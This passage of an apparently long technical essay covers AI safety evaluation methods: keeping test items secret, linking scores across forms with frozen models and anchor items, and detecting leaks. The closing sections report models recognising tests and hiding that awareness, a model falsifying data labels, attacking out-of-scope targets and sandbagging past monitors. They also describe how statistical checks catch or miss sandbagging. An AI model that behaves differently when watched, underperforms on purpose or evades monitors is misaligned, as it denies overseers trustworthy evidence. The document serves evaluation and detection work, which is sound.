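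Six of the BenchRisk paper's 11 authors are also listed on the *AILuminate* paper, which includes a pre-release version of the questionnaire. AILuminate's makers could therefore see much of the questionnaire before anyone used it to rank their benchmark. McGregor and colleagues mark the three benchmarks that share an author with BenchRisk. One of them, BBQ, scored 0 for longevity, so a shared author doesn't guarantee a good score.

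The scheme will rely on benchmark creators' statements about their precautions, without requiring evidence. This may make the scores more accurate for honest creators, who know details that outsiders don't, but it also makes the scores easier to inflate. Designers can still use the 57 failures as a checklist, regardless of the scores.

### Where new items come from

New test items can come from dated real-world material. LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests, and LiveBench draws on recent competitions, research papers and news. An evaluator who knows when a model's training data ends can limit the test to material that appeared later. A safety battery could use newly disclosed software flaws in the same way. But the material is public from the start, so it soon enters new training data, and an agent with a web browser may look up the answer.

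Test developers can keep models from training on test problems by writing new ones and keeping them secret. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), which tests models on obscure programming languages, promises at least 40 new private problems every six months, starting on 1 November 2026. The writers begin only after each refresh date, so no model that exists by then can have trained on the problems. The public ranking won't show which private problems a model solved.

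However, the ranking will combine the 40 private problems with 80 public ones. A model that passed 95% of the public problems and 60% of the private ones would score 83%, and readers would not see the gap. Publishing the private score separately would fix this, though with 40 problems that score would have a margin of error of about 15 points at a 50% pass rate.

Templates can produce thousands of items with little effort, but a hundred variants may be worth little more than a dozen unrelated items, as the arithmetic problems built from templates showed. The variants may also all lose their secrecy at once, because a developer who works out the template can train on any number of them. The supply calculation should therefore count templates rather than items. *AILuminate* required its suppliers to hand over their templates, which makes this count possible.

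Evaluators can compromise between open and secret tests by announcing the kinds of test conditions but keeping secret which ones they will use. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, proposes this for evaluations of general intelligence. The evaluator publicly registers families of test conditions, such as delays, missing tools or rephrased questions, and draws at random from each. After the test, the evaluator publishes the seeds, the numbers that started the random draws, so that anyone can repeat the draws. Reynolds has not yet tried this.

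Under the proposal, the evaluator could cheat by trying 20 seeds and keeping the one that gives the most convenient form. To prevent this, the evaluator can publish a hash of the seed beforehand, which is a short code computed from it. Nobody can practically work out the seed from the hash, provided the seed is long and random, but anyone can later confirm that the two match. The families also have to be broad. If one contains only 50 known attacks, a developer can train against all 50 without knowing which ones will be drawn.

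Language models can write test items faster than people, but the labels they give those items are unreliable. In the propensity battery by Romero and colleagues, GPT-5.1 gave the same range label as GPT-4o on only 30.5% of items, though both ends of its range were within one level of GPT-4o's on 83.2%.

The 83.2% is less impressive than it sounds, because a rater could reach 67% without reading anything. The scale runs from −3 to +3, and the items are divided equally among six labels, so answering "−2 to +2" every time would be within one level at each end for four of the six labels. The exact matches are better evidence that GPT-5.1 recognised something, because giving the same answer every time could match at most 17%. The exact-match rate varied by label, from 8% for "0 to +3" to 60% for "−2 to +3".

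Romero and colleagues say that this comparison tests only consistency, since nobody knows the items' true ranges. When items are rotated, a machine-written replacement could have the same label as the old item but a different difficulty. If many replacements do, the form's difficulty drifts while the blueprint appears unchanged. The label is best treated as a first guess, which a tryout on real systems can correct.

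Items written by a language model may also favour or handicap particular models. McGregor and colleagues suggest comparing models that might have an advantage with unrelated ones, and dropping the machine-written items if the advantage is real. Users need to know who wrote the items, but accounts of *AILuminate* conflict. MLCommons calls its 24,000 prompts "human-authored", while McGregor and colleagues list it among the benchmarks that deliberately used language models to produce data.

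### Who sees the items

Many people may see a test prompt, including its writer, a reviewer, and staff at the evaluator and at the company that runs the system under test. If the judge is a commercial model, the company behind it also receives the prompt and the response, so a developer could see items from a test of a competitor's system. Running the judge on the evaluator's own computers prevents this. Writers should also avoid drafting secret items in a commercial chatbot.

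Contracts can limit some exposure. *AILuminate*'s contracts forbid suppliers from licensing the same prompts to several parties. Logs at the company under test are harder to control. The *AILuminate* questionnaire suggests asking the company's engineers to confirm that they won't record the prompts, but counts this as a precaution only if all engineering staff do so. The European Code's limits on storing outside evaluators' test data also help, but evaluators can rarely inspect a company's servers.

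Ordinary accounts are a poor way around this because thousands of requests for dangerous information would set off companies' abuse-detection systems. MLCommons therefore arranges approved channels with the companies, but these make it easy for a company to tell which requests are test items. The cautious assumption is that a company has kept every prompt it received, whatever the contract says, and the record of uses should reflect that.

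Fewer runs and less detailed feedback slow the loss. An evaluator might allow one graded run for each version of a system and report rounded scores. Developers still need to know what to repair, so Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, recommend describing the general way in which a system failed and withholding the prompts. Their benchmark tests jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a system's refusals. These are dangerous to publish as well as easy to train against, so the disclosure rules are unusually detailed:

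| Published | Withheld from the public |
|---|---|
| Each system's overall grade, and how much worse it does under attack | Each system's results by hazard or type of attack |
| Results by hazard and type of attack, with all systems combined | The particular attacks, the finished prompts and the code |
| The scoring rubric and the judges' error rates | The judge models, their instructions and their thresholds |

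Maple and colleagues treated every disclosure as permanent and considered the worst realistic harm rather than the typical one. For weapons of mass destruction, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than the combined results. For child sexual exploitation, experts advised that results for each system would help organisations that respond to such crimes, so the team expects to publish them later.

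The team had another reason besides secrecy for withholding results. It will publish a system's result on a single hazard only with a margin of error, and it can't yet calculate an adequate one because the benchmark has only 24 original prompts per hazard and its judges still make too many mistakes.

### Checking a secret test

Outsiders who cannot see the items cannot find an incorrect answer key or a question that measures the wrong thing. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for sharing results item by item, because researchers could use them to identify contaminated or outdated items and decide which to keep. This is a serious objection to keeping items private, because the statistics in a retirement rule come from item-level results, and a private evaluator may not have enough systems or staff to analyse them well.

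It's safer to publish a table of passes and failures after the items retire, even if the table omits the prompts. A developer that has kept the prompts also has its own model's responses, and after a few sittings it could probably match the rows to the items by their pattern of passes.

While the items are still secret, the evaluator can publish the blueprint, the scoring rubric, the retirement rules and the judges' error rates. The evaluator can also publish a hash of each complete test form before the test is given. When the items are released, anyone can use the hash to confirm that they are the ones used and that none have been removed.

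Delayed release lets outsiders examine the items. In the supply example, about 1,600 items a year would reach their second use and become available for publication. Researchers could look for faulty items and correct old scores, though they couldn't trust the released items' results for models trained after the release. The evaluator should hold back any retired item that shares a template with one still in use.

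Some items can never be published, because a prompt that no longer works on the newest systems may still get instructions for a weapon out of an older open-weight model, and nobody can repair every downloaded copy. Outside reviewers are therefore the only check on these items. Maple and colleagues keep the prompts, responses and scoring records for authorised auditors, and argue that verification shouldn't depend on developers' claims alone. So far, an MLCommons member organisation has reviewed the attacks, but a reviewer with no ties to MLCommons would be more convincing.

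Such a review can be small. If a reviewer rescores 299 randomly chosen responses and finds no errors, the formula for rare failures gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. The reviewer has to choose the sample, because an evaluator who picks the responses can leave out the doubtful ones.

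## Keeping scores comparable when the items change

Suppose the example system passes 88% of its safeguard items in March and 82% in June. Each form has 400 items, and nearly all of June's are new because the evaluator retired most of March's. Either the system has become less safe or the new items are harder, and the evaluator can't tell which from the two scores. If release requires 85%, the explanation affects the developer's release plans. The evaluator therefore has to link the forms by converting June's score to March's scale.

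### Three ways to link two forms

One way to compare the difficulty of the two forms is to run unchanged systems on both. If they score lower on June's, June's items are harder. March's version of the system is often the best one to use, if the developer has kept it. If it also scores about 82% on June's form, the update has probably not made the system worse.

Another way is to draw both forms at random from one bank, following the same blueprint. The forms are then equally hard on average, and the evaluator only has to allow for chance differences in difficulty. If the items' pass rates have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the margin for that difference is 4.2 points with 400 items in each form and 11.8 points with 50. This works only if every item was already in the bank in March. Items written in May could be harder as a group, perhaps because the writers had read March's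 results.

The remaining way is to put some of the same items, the anchors, in both forms. Results on the anchors show how much the systems differ, so the evaluator can attribute the rest of the difference in scores to the new items. Examination boards often use this design because each sitting of an exam usually has different candidates.

Scores on reworded versions of March's items still need to be linked to the March scores. *Quantifying AI Psychology* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes making parallel forms of psychological tests by paraphrasing questions or changing the objects in them. Most of the nine models tested gave consistent answers when a noun was changed, but changes to a question's logic often led to inconsistent answers. A reworded item can therefore be harder or easier than the original, and a developer who has learned the original may recognise it.

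### A worked example with frozen models

A reference model is one that the evaluator keeps unchanged and runs on every form. Suppose there are three:

| | March's form | June's form | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model A | 70% | 64% | −6 points |
| Reference model B | 80% | 74% | −6 points |
| Reference model C | 90% | 84% | −6 points |
| Average of the three | 80% | 74% | −6 points |
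| System under test | 88% | 82% | −6 points |

The reference models haven't changed, but their average score fell six points, so June's form is six points harder. A score of 82% in June therefore corresponds to 88% in March. The system beat the average reference model by eight points both times, so there is no sign that it has become less safe.

If the items on both forms were drawn at random from the same bank, a gap of six points or more would occur less than 1% of the time, so the new items are probably harder as a group.

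The conversion works because the system's score lies between those of models B and C. Outside that range, it can produce impossible scores. For example, a score of 95% in June would convert to 101%. The evaluator should choose reference models that score on both sides of the cut score and check whether the same correction applies at every score level.

Whether the gap between two models changes when the test changes can depend on the scale. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared the scores of six models on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In plain percentages, two models ten points apart on MMLU were about 13 points apart on MMLU-Pro. On the two-parameter model's scale, the gaps were almost the same on both tests. Six models are too few to settle which scale is right, and the tests differ in their answer options and the kind of reasoning they require,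 as well as in difficulty.

### How much error the link adds

Estimating the error from the spread among the three reference models would understate it, because all three answered the same items. Each dropped by exactly six points, so the estimate would be zero. But June's form might happen to include many attacks written in code, which the system under test handles unusually badly. The system would then look less safe than it is against attacks in general, and adding more reference models would not correct this.

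A better estimate starts from individual items. For each one, the evaluator subtracts the reference models' average result from the system's result, then calculates the variance of these differences on each form. With n items on each form, the standard error of the linked change is

SE = sqrt((v₁ + v₂) / n)

where v₁ and v₂ are the two variances. If any two systems' results on an item have a correlation of 0.4, v₁ is about 0.096 and v₂ about 0.126 in this example. The standard error is 2.4 points and the margin is 4.6 points, so the result is consistent with no change but also with a real decline of four points.

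| Items on each form | Reference models | Margin of the linked change |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 3 | 4.6 points |
| 400 | 30 | 3.9 points |
| 400 | Unlimited | 3.8 points |
| 800 | 3 | 3.3 points |

Going from three reference models to 30 helps less than doubling the number of items. Extra reference models give a better estimate of how hard each form is for systems in general, but only more items can reduce the chance that a form is unusually easy or hard for the system under test.

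### What frozen models can and cannot do

Unlike a person, who may remember an earlier exam or be tired by it, a frozen model starts afresh each time, provided the evaluator switches off any memory feature. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) took advantage of this when they split large item banks into parts, estimated the item values in each part separately, and linked the parts through models that had answered every item. Human candidates could rarely be used to link the parts this way, because each would have to answer thousands of items.

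But commercial models don't stay available. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) updated its measure of task length and re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models scored on the old scale, partly because some were no longer public. Van der Wal and colleagues warn that a model still available over the internet may also have changed. Open-weight models avoid both problems because the evaluator can keep a private copy.

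Results from old models, like those from weak models in an item tryout, reveal little about items that only new models can pass. For example, if two items have discrimination a = 1 and difficulties of 3 and 5, a reference model at θ = 0 passes the first about 5% of the time and the second about 1%. Three such models will usually fail both items, so the evaluator can't tell which is harder. But a new system at θ = 4 would pass the first 73% of the time and the second 27%.

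The same problem affects links between whole benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes how the research organisation Epoch AI placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI used the formula of the two-parameter model, with the score on a benchmark in place of the chance of passing an item. The AI model's capability C replaces θ, and the benchmark's difficulty D and slope α replace b and a.

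Because only differences between C and D matter, the researchers had to fix a zero and a unit. They set D = 0 and α = 1 for WinoGrande, an older and relatively easy benchmark.

The researchers had scores for only 1,324 combinations of model and benchmark, about a fifth of those possible. Comparing scores across benchmarks depended on models that had been tested on several of them, so the researchers excluded any model with scores on three or fewer. They acknowledge that they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models did well on them.

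This method works well for studying long trends but is too coarse for a release decision. Many of the scores came from outside sources that ran models under different conditions, and a single score can't show that a model is strong in one area and weak in another. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one involving images.

Evaluators can avoid the worst of this by adding a recent model to the references every few months, while the older ones still pass some items. When a system falls outside the range of the reference models, *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) suggests generating new items near that system's limit and adding them to the existing scale.

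### When one correction does not fit every system

METR's update shows how uneven a change of items can be. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It revised 53 tasks, added 73 and removed 15, which increased the total from 170 to 228.

| Model | Old time horizon | New time horizon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
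| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |

An evaluator who used only GPT-4 as a reference would conclude that the new suite was much harder, and one who used only GPT-5 that it was much easier. The change also made progress after 2023 appear faster, shortening the estimated doubling time for horizons from 165 days to 131.

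Some of this is noise, since the new estimates generally fell within the old margins of error. But Costa analysed seven of the models with estimates on both scales and found that if one model's horizon was twice another's on the old scale, it was about 2.3 times the other's on the new one. The 95% interval was 2.0 to 2.6, so the evidence that the scale stretched is fairly weak. He estimates that detecting a 10% stretch in METR's scale would take about 31 systems measured on both scales, if their results were as noisy and as widely spread as those of the seven. Choosing systems from across the old range could change that number considerably.

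METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid rules for choosing them. A blueprint that fixes the share of easy, medium and hard tasks would reduce this problem. METR keeps the old and new results as separately labelled series, which is honest but leaves readers to compare them.

Hugging Face's public leaderboard has a similar break between its first and second versions. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, analysed them as two separate studies. He also objects that averaging a model's results treats all items as equally difficult. An average of 70% on one version therefore may not mean the same as 70% on the other, although models with scores on both could serve as reference points for comparing them.

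### Linking through anchor items

Anchors allow the newest systems to contribute to the link, even if nobody has kept an old model. In June, the evaluator fits the two-parameter model to June's results alone. The zero of that scale is the average level of June's systems, and if these are stronger than March's, every anchor will appear easier than it did in March. In practice a form needs far more than five anchors, but five are enough to show the calculation:

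| Anchor | Difficulty on March's scale | Difficulty on June's scale | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −1.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.0 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The average difference is 0.4, so the evaluator adds 0.4 to every level and difficulty on June's scale. A system at θ = 1.1 in June is at 1.5 on March's scale. To report this as a percentage, the evaluator predicts the system's chance of passing each March item at θ = 1.5 and averages those chances.

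Adding a constant assumes that one unit means the same on both scales. If June's systems are more alike than March's, the unit is smaller. The mean-sigma method, which Li, Tang and colleagues used, corrects for this:

θ on March's scale = A × θ on June's scale + B

A is the standard deviation of the anchors' difficulties in March divided by their standard deviation in June. B is the anchors' average difficulty in March minus A times their average difficulty in June. Here A is 0.98 and B is 0.39, so applying them is almost the same as adding 0.4.

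*Growing Pains*, by Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, recommends a variant for growing collections of benchmarks that keeps the old items' values fixed and estimates only those of the new items. This leaves old scores unchanged, but it also preserves any mistakes in the old values.

The standard error of the link is roughly the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of anchors. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.3, the margin of error for a system with an 80% pass rate is about three percentage points with ten anchors and 1.3 points with 50. Every system on June's form receives the same correction, so averaging over many systems doesn't reduce this error. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) therefore repeats the link for many plausible sets of item values and includes the resulting uncertainty in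 later estimates.

Errors also accumulate if each form links only to the one before it. After 16 quarterly links, the typical error is four times that of a single link. Running the same reference models on the first form and the latest one gives a direct comparison over those four years.

### What a leaked anchor does

Anchors are the most exposed items in a battery because developers receive them repeatedly. Suppose anchor 5 leaks, and June's systems pass it so often that its difficulty on June's scale appears to be −1.4 instead of 0.6. The difference between its March and June difficulties rises from 0.4 to 2.4, and the average difference across the five anchors doubles to 0.8.

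Every June system's score is then 0.4 too high. The systems look stronger than they are because they do well on the leaked anchor. They pass the new items at their ordinary rate, so those items look harder than they are, and the conversion raises every system's score to compensate. For a system with a true pass rate of 80%, the error adds almost six percentage points, enough to hide a real decline in its safeguards.

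The median difference in this example is still 0.4, so using the median instead of the average would solve the problem as long as most anchors remain secret. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) used simulated prompts to test a method of choosing anchors, and treated changes that all go in one direction as the worst case for bias. Leaks cause this kind of change because they nearly always make items easier.

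### Finding anchors that have drifted

*Item Response Theory* (2021) notes that a change in an item's estimated values can reveal a leak. It is hard to tell which items have changed, because the evaluator measures each one relative to the others. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) illustrates this with a 13-item exam that two groups took. When the analysts used the first item as the anchor, assuming it was equally hard for both groups, almost all the others appeared to differ. Changing the anchor moved all the differences up or down together and led to a different conclusion.

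A common procedure starts with a provisional set of anchors, removes any that seem to have changed, and repeats the analysis until the set is stable. But *Differential Item Functioning* (2026) warns that a bad anchor can hide changes in some items and create apparent changes in others. If every anchor leaked and became easier by the same amount, the set would look stable, and an analyst could not tell from the anchors alone whether they had leaked or all the systems had improved.

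The evaluator therefore needs evidence from outside the anchors:

- **Frozen models.** A difference of differences can show whether the system leads the reference models by more on the anchors than on new items, which would suggest exposure.
- **Age.** If anchors in their fifth sitting imply a much larger improvement than those in their second, the older ones have probably leaked.
- **Developers.** If an anchor has become easier only for one company's systems, that company may have learned it.

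A suspicious result on the last check can also have an innocent explanation, because some items suit one family of models. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) selects items for a shorter comparison test without using results from the owner of the model under test. Its "anchors" serve a purpose other than linking, but the same precaution would stop a developer's results from determining which anchors the evaluator uses to judge that developer's systems.

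Examination boards can automate part of this work. *Item Quality Control in Educational Testing* (2020) simulated a bank of 500 items in which software flagged items that seemed to have changed. The median number flagged at a time stayed below three, few enough for people to review. Changes would take longer to detect in an AI battery because it has far fewer test-takers. With 20 systems and an expected pass rate of 50%, an anchor item's pass rate would have to rise by about 22 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance variation.

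### Replacing the anchors

An evaluator can replace a battery's anchors gradually. Suppose each form has 1,000 items, including 200 anchors. Each quarter, the evaluator retires the 50 oldest anchors and replaces them with 50 ordinary items from the previous form. The new anchors have already appeared once, so they can link that form to the new one immediately.

| Schedule | Sittings per anchor | Items shared with the previous form | Items shared with the form a year earlier |
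|---|---|---|---|
| Never replace anchors | Unlimited | 200 | 200 |
| Replace 50 each quarter | 5 | 200 | 50 |
| Replace all 200 each quarter | 2 | 200 | 0 |

All three schedules require 800 new items for each later form. Replacing every anchor each quarter fits a rule of retiring items after two sittings, but leaves no direct link to the form a year earlier. Replacing 50 anchors a quarter keeps a small direct link, but developers see each anchor five times. Replacing every anchor is safer if the evaluator has good reference models that cover the systems' range. Otherwise, the evaluator probably has to accept more exposure.

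The evaluator could also keep a separate set of anchors that it uses only once a year. If scores improve much less on the annual set than on the quarterly one, the quarterly anchors have probably leaked.

Goldfarb and colleagues aim to keep 65% of their test items stable, compared with 20% in this example. They lock this core before each evaluation, do not change it in response to models' results, and keep the test sets unpublished. The large core makes comparisons more precise, but it also means a leak would distort the overall score more. If the pass rate on the stable items rose from 80% to 90% because they had leaked, the overall score would rise by 6.5 points even if results on the new items stayed the same. Reporting scores for the stable and new items separately would show the gap.

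Even with a locked core, the evaluator needs a rule for removing leaked anchors and should write it before the run, as with the other retirement rules.

### Keeping the test conditions fixed

A link between items assumes that nothing else about the test has changed, including the harness, the software that gives a model its tasks and manages its memory and tools. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, reported two results on 3 September for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which AI agents have to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a different one.

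GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep, and 99.9% with a second harness. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the second harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that it can reuse earlier work. The higher score also cost less to produce, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored with the standard harness. A like-for-like comparison would have used Astra's 62.7%.

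Both of Astra's scores are valid. The score from the standard harness is better for comparing different companies' systems or following them over time. The higher score is better evidence of what Astra can do, which matters more when testing for dangerous capabilities. A battery can report one series under fixed conditions and another with the best available harness, but it should measure trends only from the fixed series.

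The evaluator should record the harness, tools, standing instructions, number of attempts and computing budget for every run. If one of these has to change, the evaluator should test the same systems on the same set of items under both the old and new conditions. When METR replaced its testing software, it tested five models on its old tasks with both the old and new software. Two of them, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher with the old software. METR concluded that the change of software explained only a small part of the difference between its old and new scales.

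Evaluators can use reference models to detect unrecorded changes in test conditions. Before comparing forms, the evaluator can run the reference models on March's form again in June. If model B scores 80% in March and 75% in June on identical items, and repeated runs rule out chance, something in the test conditions has changed.

An updated judge model is one possible cause of the apparent decline, and the evaluator can check for it by regrading saved responses, without running the system again. Suppose March's judge passed 88% of the system's March responses, and June's judge passes 85% of them. Stricter judging then accounts for three points of the decline, because both judges graded the same responses.

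## When the model under test behaves differently from the model in use

A model may behave differently in testing and in use, even if every test item is new, secret and correctly linked to the old scale. It may recognise the style of a test without having seen the items, and then behave better or hide what it can do. The company may also serve customers a different version from the one the evaluator tested.

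### How well models recognise a test

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of AI conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. A question that worked well on one model could work badly on another, so they chose up to five questions for each model from a list of 20.

The measure of success was the AUROC, the chance that a random test transcript gets a higher "this is a test" score than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

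An AUROC of 0.88 could belong to a model that correctly suspects 80% of tests and wrongly suspects 20% of real conversations. Suppose this model never takes a forbidden shortcut when it suspects a test, but takes one in 10% of all other tasks. The battery would measure a rate of 2%, while the rate in real conversations would be 8%. Adding items to the battery would only narrow the margin of error around the 2%.

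Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they treat the results as an upper limit on what the models would notice unprompted. Treating them this way assumes that the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked. Asking about tests may also make a model more suspicious, but this doesn't affect the AUROC if suspicion rises equally for both kinds of transcript.

The real conversations came from public collections, which may not resemble any company's traffic. The choice of transcripts also affects the scores. In a separate experiment with six models, which model had written a real-use transcript explained about 11% of the variation in scores, and all six rated one Claude model's transcripts the most realistic.

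### Awareness that a model does not mention

It is easier to count how often a model mentions being tested in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate rose from 20% to 80% during training. This count is a lower limit on how often a model recognises a test, because it can do so without writing about it.

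Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared the written responses of six open-weight models with their internal activity. They used 16 pairs of prompts to find an internal signal that differed depending on whether the model was told it was talking to a real user or an evaluator. At the best layer of each model, this signal separated benchmark questions from ordinary chats with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet an automated judge found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's written responses.

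The two measures also disagreed on individual prompts. Their correlation stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no stronger than a random internal signal could produce. The measured signal probably has something to do with awareness, because four models mentioned tests more often when the researchers artificially strengthened it. But the models were fairly small, and the benchmark questions differed from the chats in subject as well as purpose, which may explain part of the separation.

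A fall in how often a model mentions being tested is therefore weak reassurance. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes a passage from that model's system card (the report a developer publishes about a model) in which Anthropic reported fewer such mentions than for the previous Opus. Anthropic added that other analysis suggested the model could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it. For a later model, according to the commentary *Claude Opus 4.8*, mentions of testing rose while results from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, pointed the other way.

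### What awareness does to a result

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days to test a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, given this awareness and the short testing period.

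Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In simulated cybersecurity exercises run by the UK's AISI, Astra attacked targets outside the scope of its task, and its reasoning often included the possibility that the environment was fake. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that nothing is real, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would act on real systems. AISI has not settled whether this is the case, and notes that in earlier incidents other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting out of scope.

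OpenAI suggests that evaluators can treat a test much like a contaminated one if the model reasons about how it is being graded. That is sensible when the model passes a propensity test, but it would be a mistake to discard a failure for the same reason, since a model in use could mistake a real situation for a test and fail in the same way. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by NPR, thinks evaluators are losing the ability to test how models behave when they believe nobody is watching.

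### Checking whether the pattern of passes is plausible

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried three checks that need only a system's responses. The first, person-fit, comes from exams, where a candidate who fails the easy questions and passes the hard ones may have cheated or answered carelessly.

Suppose two systems each pass three of the six items on a safeguard test. Because every item has the same discrimination, a = 1, both systems get the same estimated level, θ = 0.

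| Item difficulty | −2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a pass at θ = 0 | 92% | 82% | 62% | 38% | 18% | 8% |
| System A | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| System B | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Multiplying the chances of the six results gives 22% for system A's pattern and 0.007% for system B's. The person-fit statistic puts this on a standard scale:

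l_z = (log of the pattern's probability − its expected value) / its standard deviation

Here the expected value is −2.81 and the standard deviation is 1.29, so l_z is about +1.0 for A and −5.2 for B. A strongly negative value means the pattern is unlikely for a system at that level. System B might be unusually cautious about one subject, which would explain why it refuses the hardest requests there but complies with easier ones elsewhere. A real check needs many more than six items.

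To test the check on known cases, the researchers told models in the system prompt that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. This made the models sandbag by looking safer than usual, some on every item, some only in the harm category where they were weakest, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared. The check used 196 items and flagged any run with an l_z of −0.87 or lower, a cut-off that also flags 10% of ordinary models.

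| Where the model sandbagged | Runs flagged by person-fit | Change in θ | Runs flagged by person-fit or ability shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every item | 35% (11 of 31) | 1.69 (median) | 94% to 97% |
| Weakest harm category | 90% (28 of 31) | 0.24 to 0.35 | 94% to 97% |
| Items with a trigger phrase | 97% (29 of 30) | 0.24 to 0.35 | 94% to 97% |

Person-fit misses most models that sandbag everywhere because they look like strict, honest models. The wording of the instruction also affected detection. Person-fit caught 70% of these runs when the prompt offered an incentive, but only 18% to 20% with the other two wordings.

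A false-alarm rate of 10% is high if sandbagging is rare. Suppose five systems in 100 sandbag in one harm category. Person-fit would flag four or five of them along with nine or ten honest systems, so about two-thirds of the flags would be wrong. Retesting a flagged system may not help, because an honest system with an unusual profile will probably look unusual again.

### Comparing a system with its own history

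The ability-shift check estimates θ from 40 items and compares it with the system's earlier level. If each item provides 0.4 units of information, the total is 16 and the standard error is 0.25. Even if the earlier level is known exactly, the margin of error is about 0.5, so a change of 1.69 stands out but one of 0.3 doesn't. This check is therefore better at finding models that sandbag on every item, and it caught 84% of those runs. Running both checks produces more false alarms than running either alone, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues don't give a combined rate.

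If a model has sandbagged since its first test, its past scores are misleading, and its performance may never appear to change. The evaluator also needs to put the old and new test items on the same scale, and an error in doing so could look like a change in the system.

The most important limit is that the researchers prompted the models to sandbag and did not train them to evade the checks. A model that deliberately kept its pattern of passes plausible and its level steady would be harder to catch, so the 94% to 97% is not a detection rate for such a model. The experiment also tested only models that exaggerated their caution, so it doesn't show how well the checks would detect a model hiding a dangerous capability. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to underperform, could do so without being detected by monitors designed to catch sandbagging. Those monitors work differently from person-fit,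 but the result is a reason not to rely on any one check.

### Changes behind an interface

Two systems can have the same θ but fail different items. For example, if each passes 30 of 40 items, but one fails ten requests in code and the other fails ten in foreign languages, they disagree on 20 items. A response fingerprint uses such differences to check whether a service still behaves like the model the evaluator tested. The evaluator saves the tested model's result on each item, then later runs the same items on the service and compares the results.

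For 99.5% of the 8,911 pairs of models in the study, 40 items from at least one of the eight benchmarks were enough to tell the two models apart by performance level alone. The other 41 pairs disagreed on a median of 1,052 items across the full collection. The researchers then repeated 500 items on each of 16 online services and correctly identified 13 of the 14 distinct models. Two listings were probably the same model under two names, because they disagreed with each other on 8.0% to 9.4% of items, slightly less than either disagreed with itself when the items were repeated.

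Results from an unchanged service also vary between runs, because of randomness, different servers and the judge. The typical disagreement between runs was 2.8% on one benchmark with a stable judge and 25% on TruthfulQA, whose judge turns a similarity score into a pass or fail. The evaluator therefore has to repeat the same items several times at the start to learn how much disagreement is normal.

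One service's TruthfulQA results differed from those of two months earlier on 33.6% of items. The researchers compared this with a baseline of 2.0% and concluded that the service had changed. Their conclusion depends heavily on that baseline, because the difference would be much less striking against the typical 25%.

A clear mismatch doesn't prove that the company replaced the model, because compressing the model to run it more cheaply or changing the software that serves it can also alter its responses. Any of these changes could make the earlier test out of date for users. An evaluator can check for a mismatch by repeating harmless or retired test items through an ordinary customer account, without exposing the secret items or setting off abuse detection.

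### What a shift between sittings can mean

Suppose the example system's level on the safeguard test rises from 0.4 in March to 1.6 in June. The ability check would flag a rise this large, but sandbagging is only one possible explanation.

| Explanation | Evidence in its favour |
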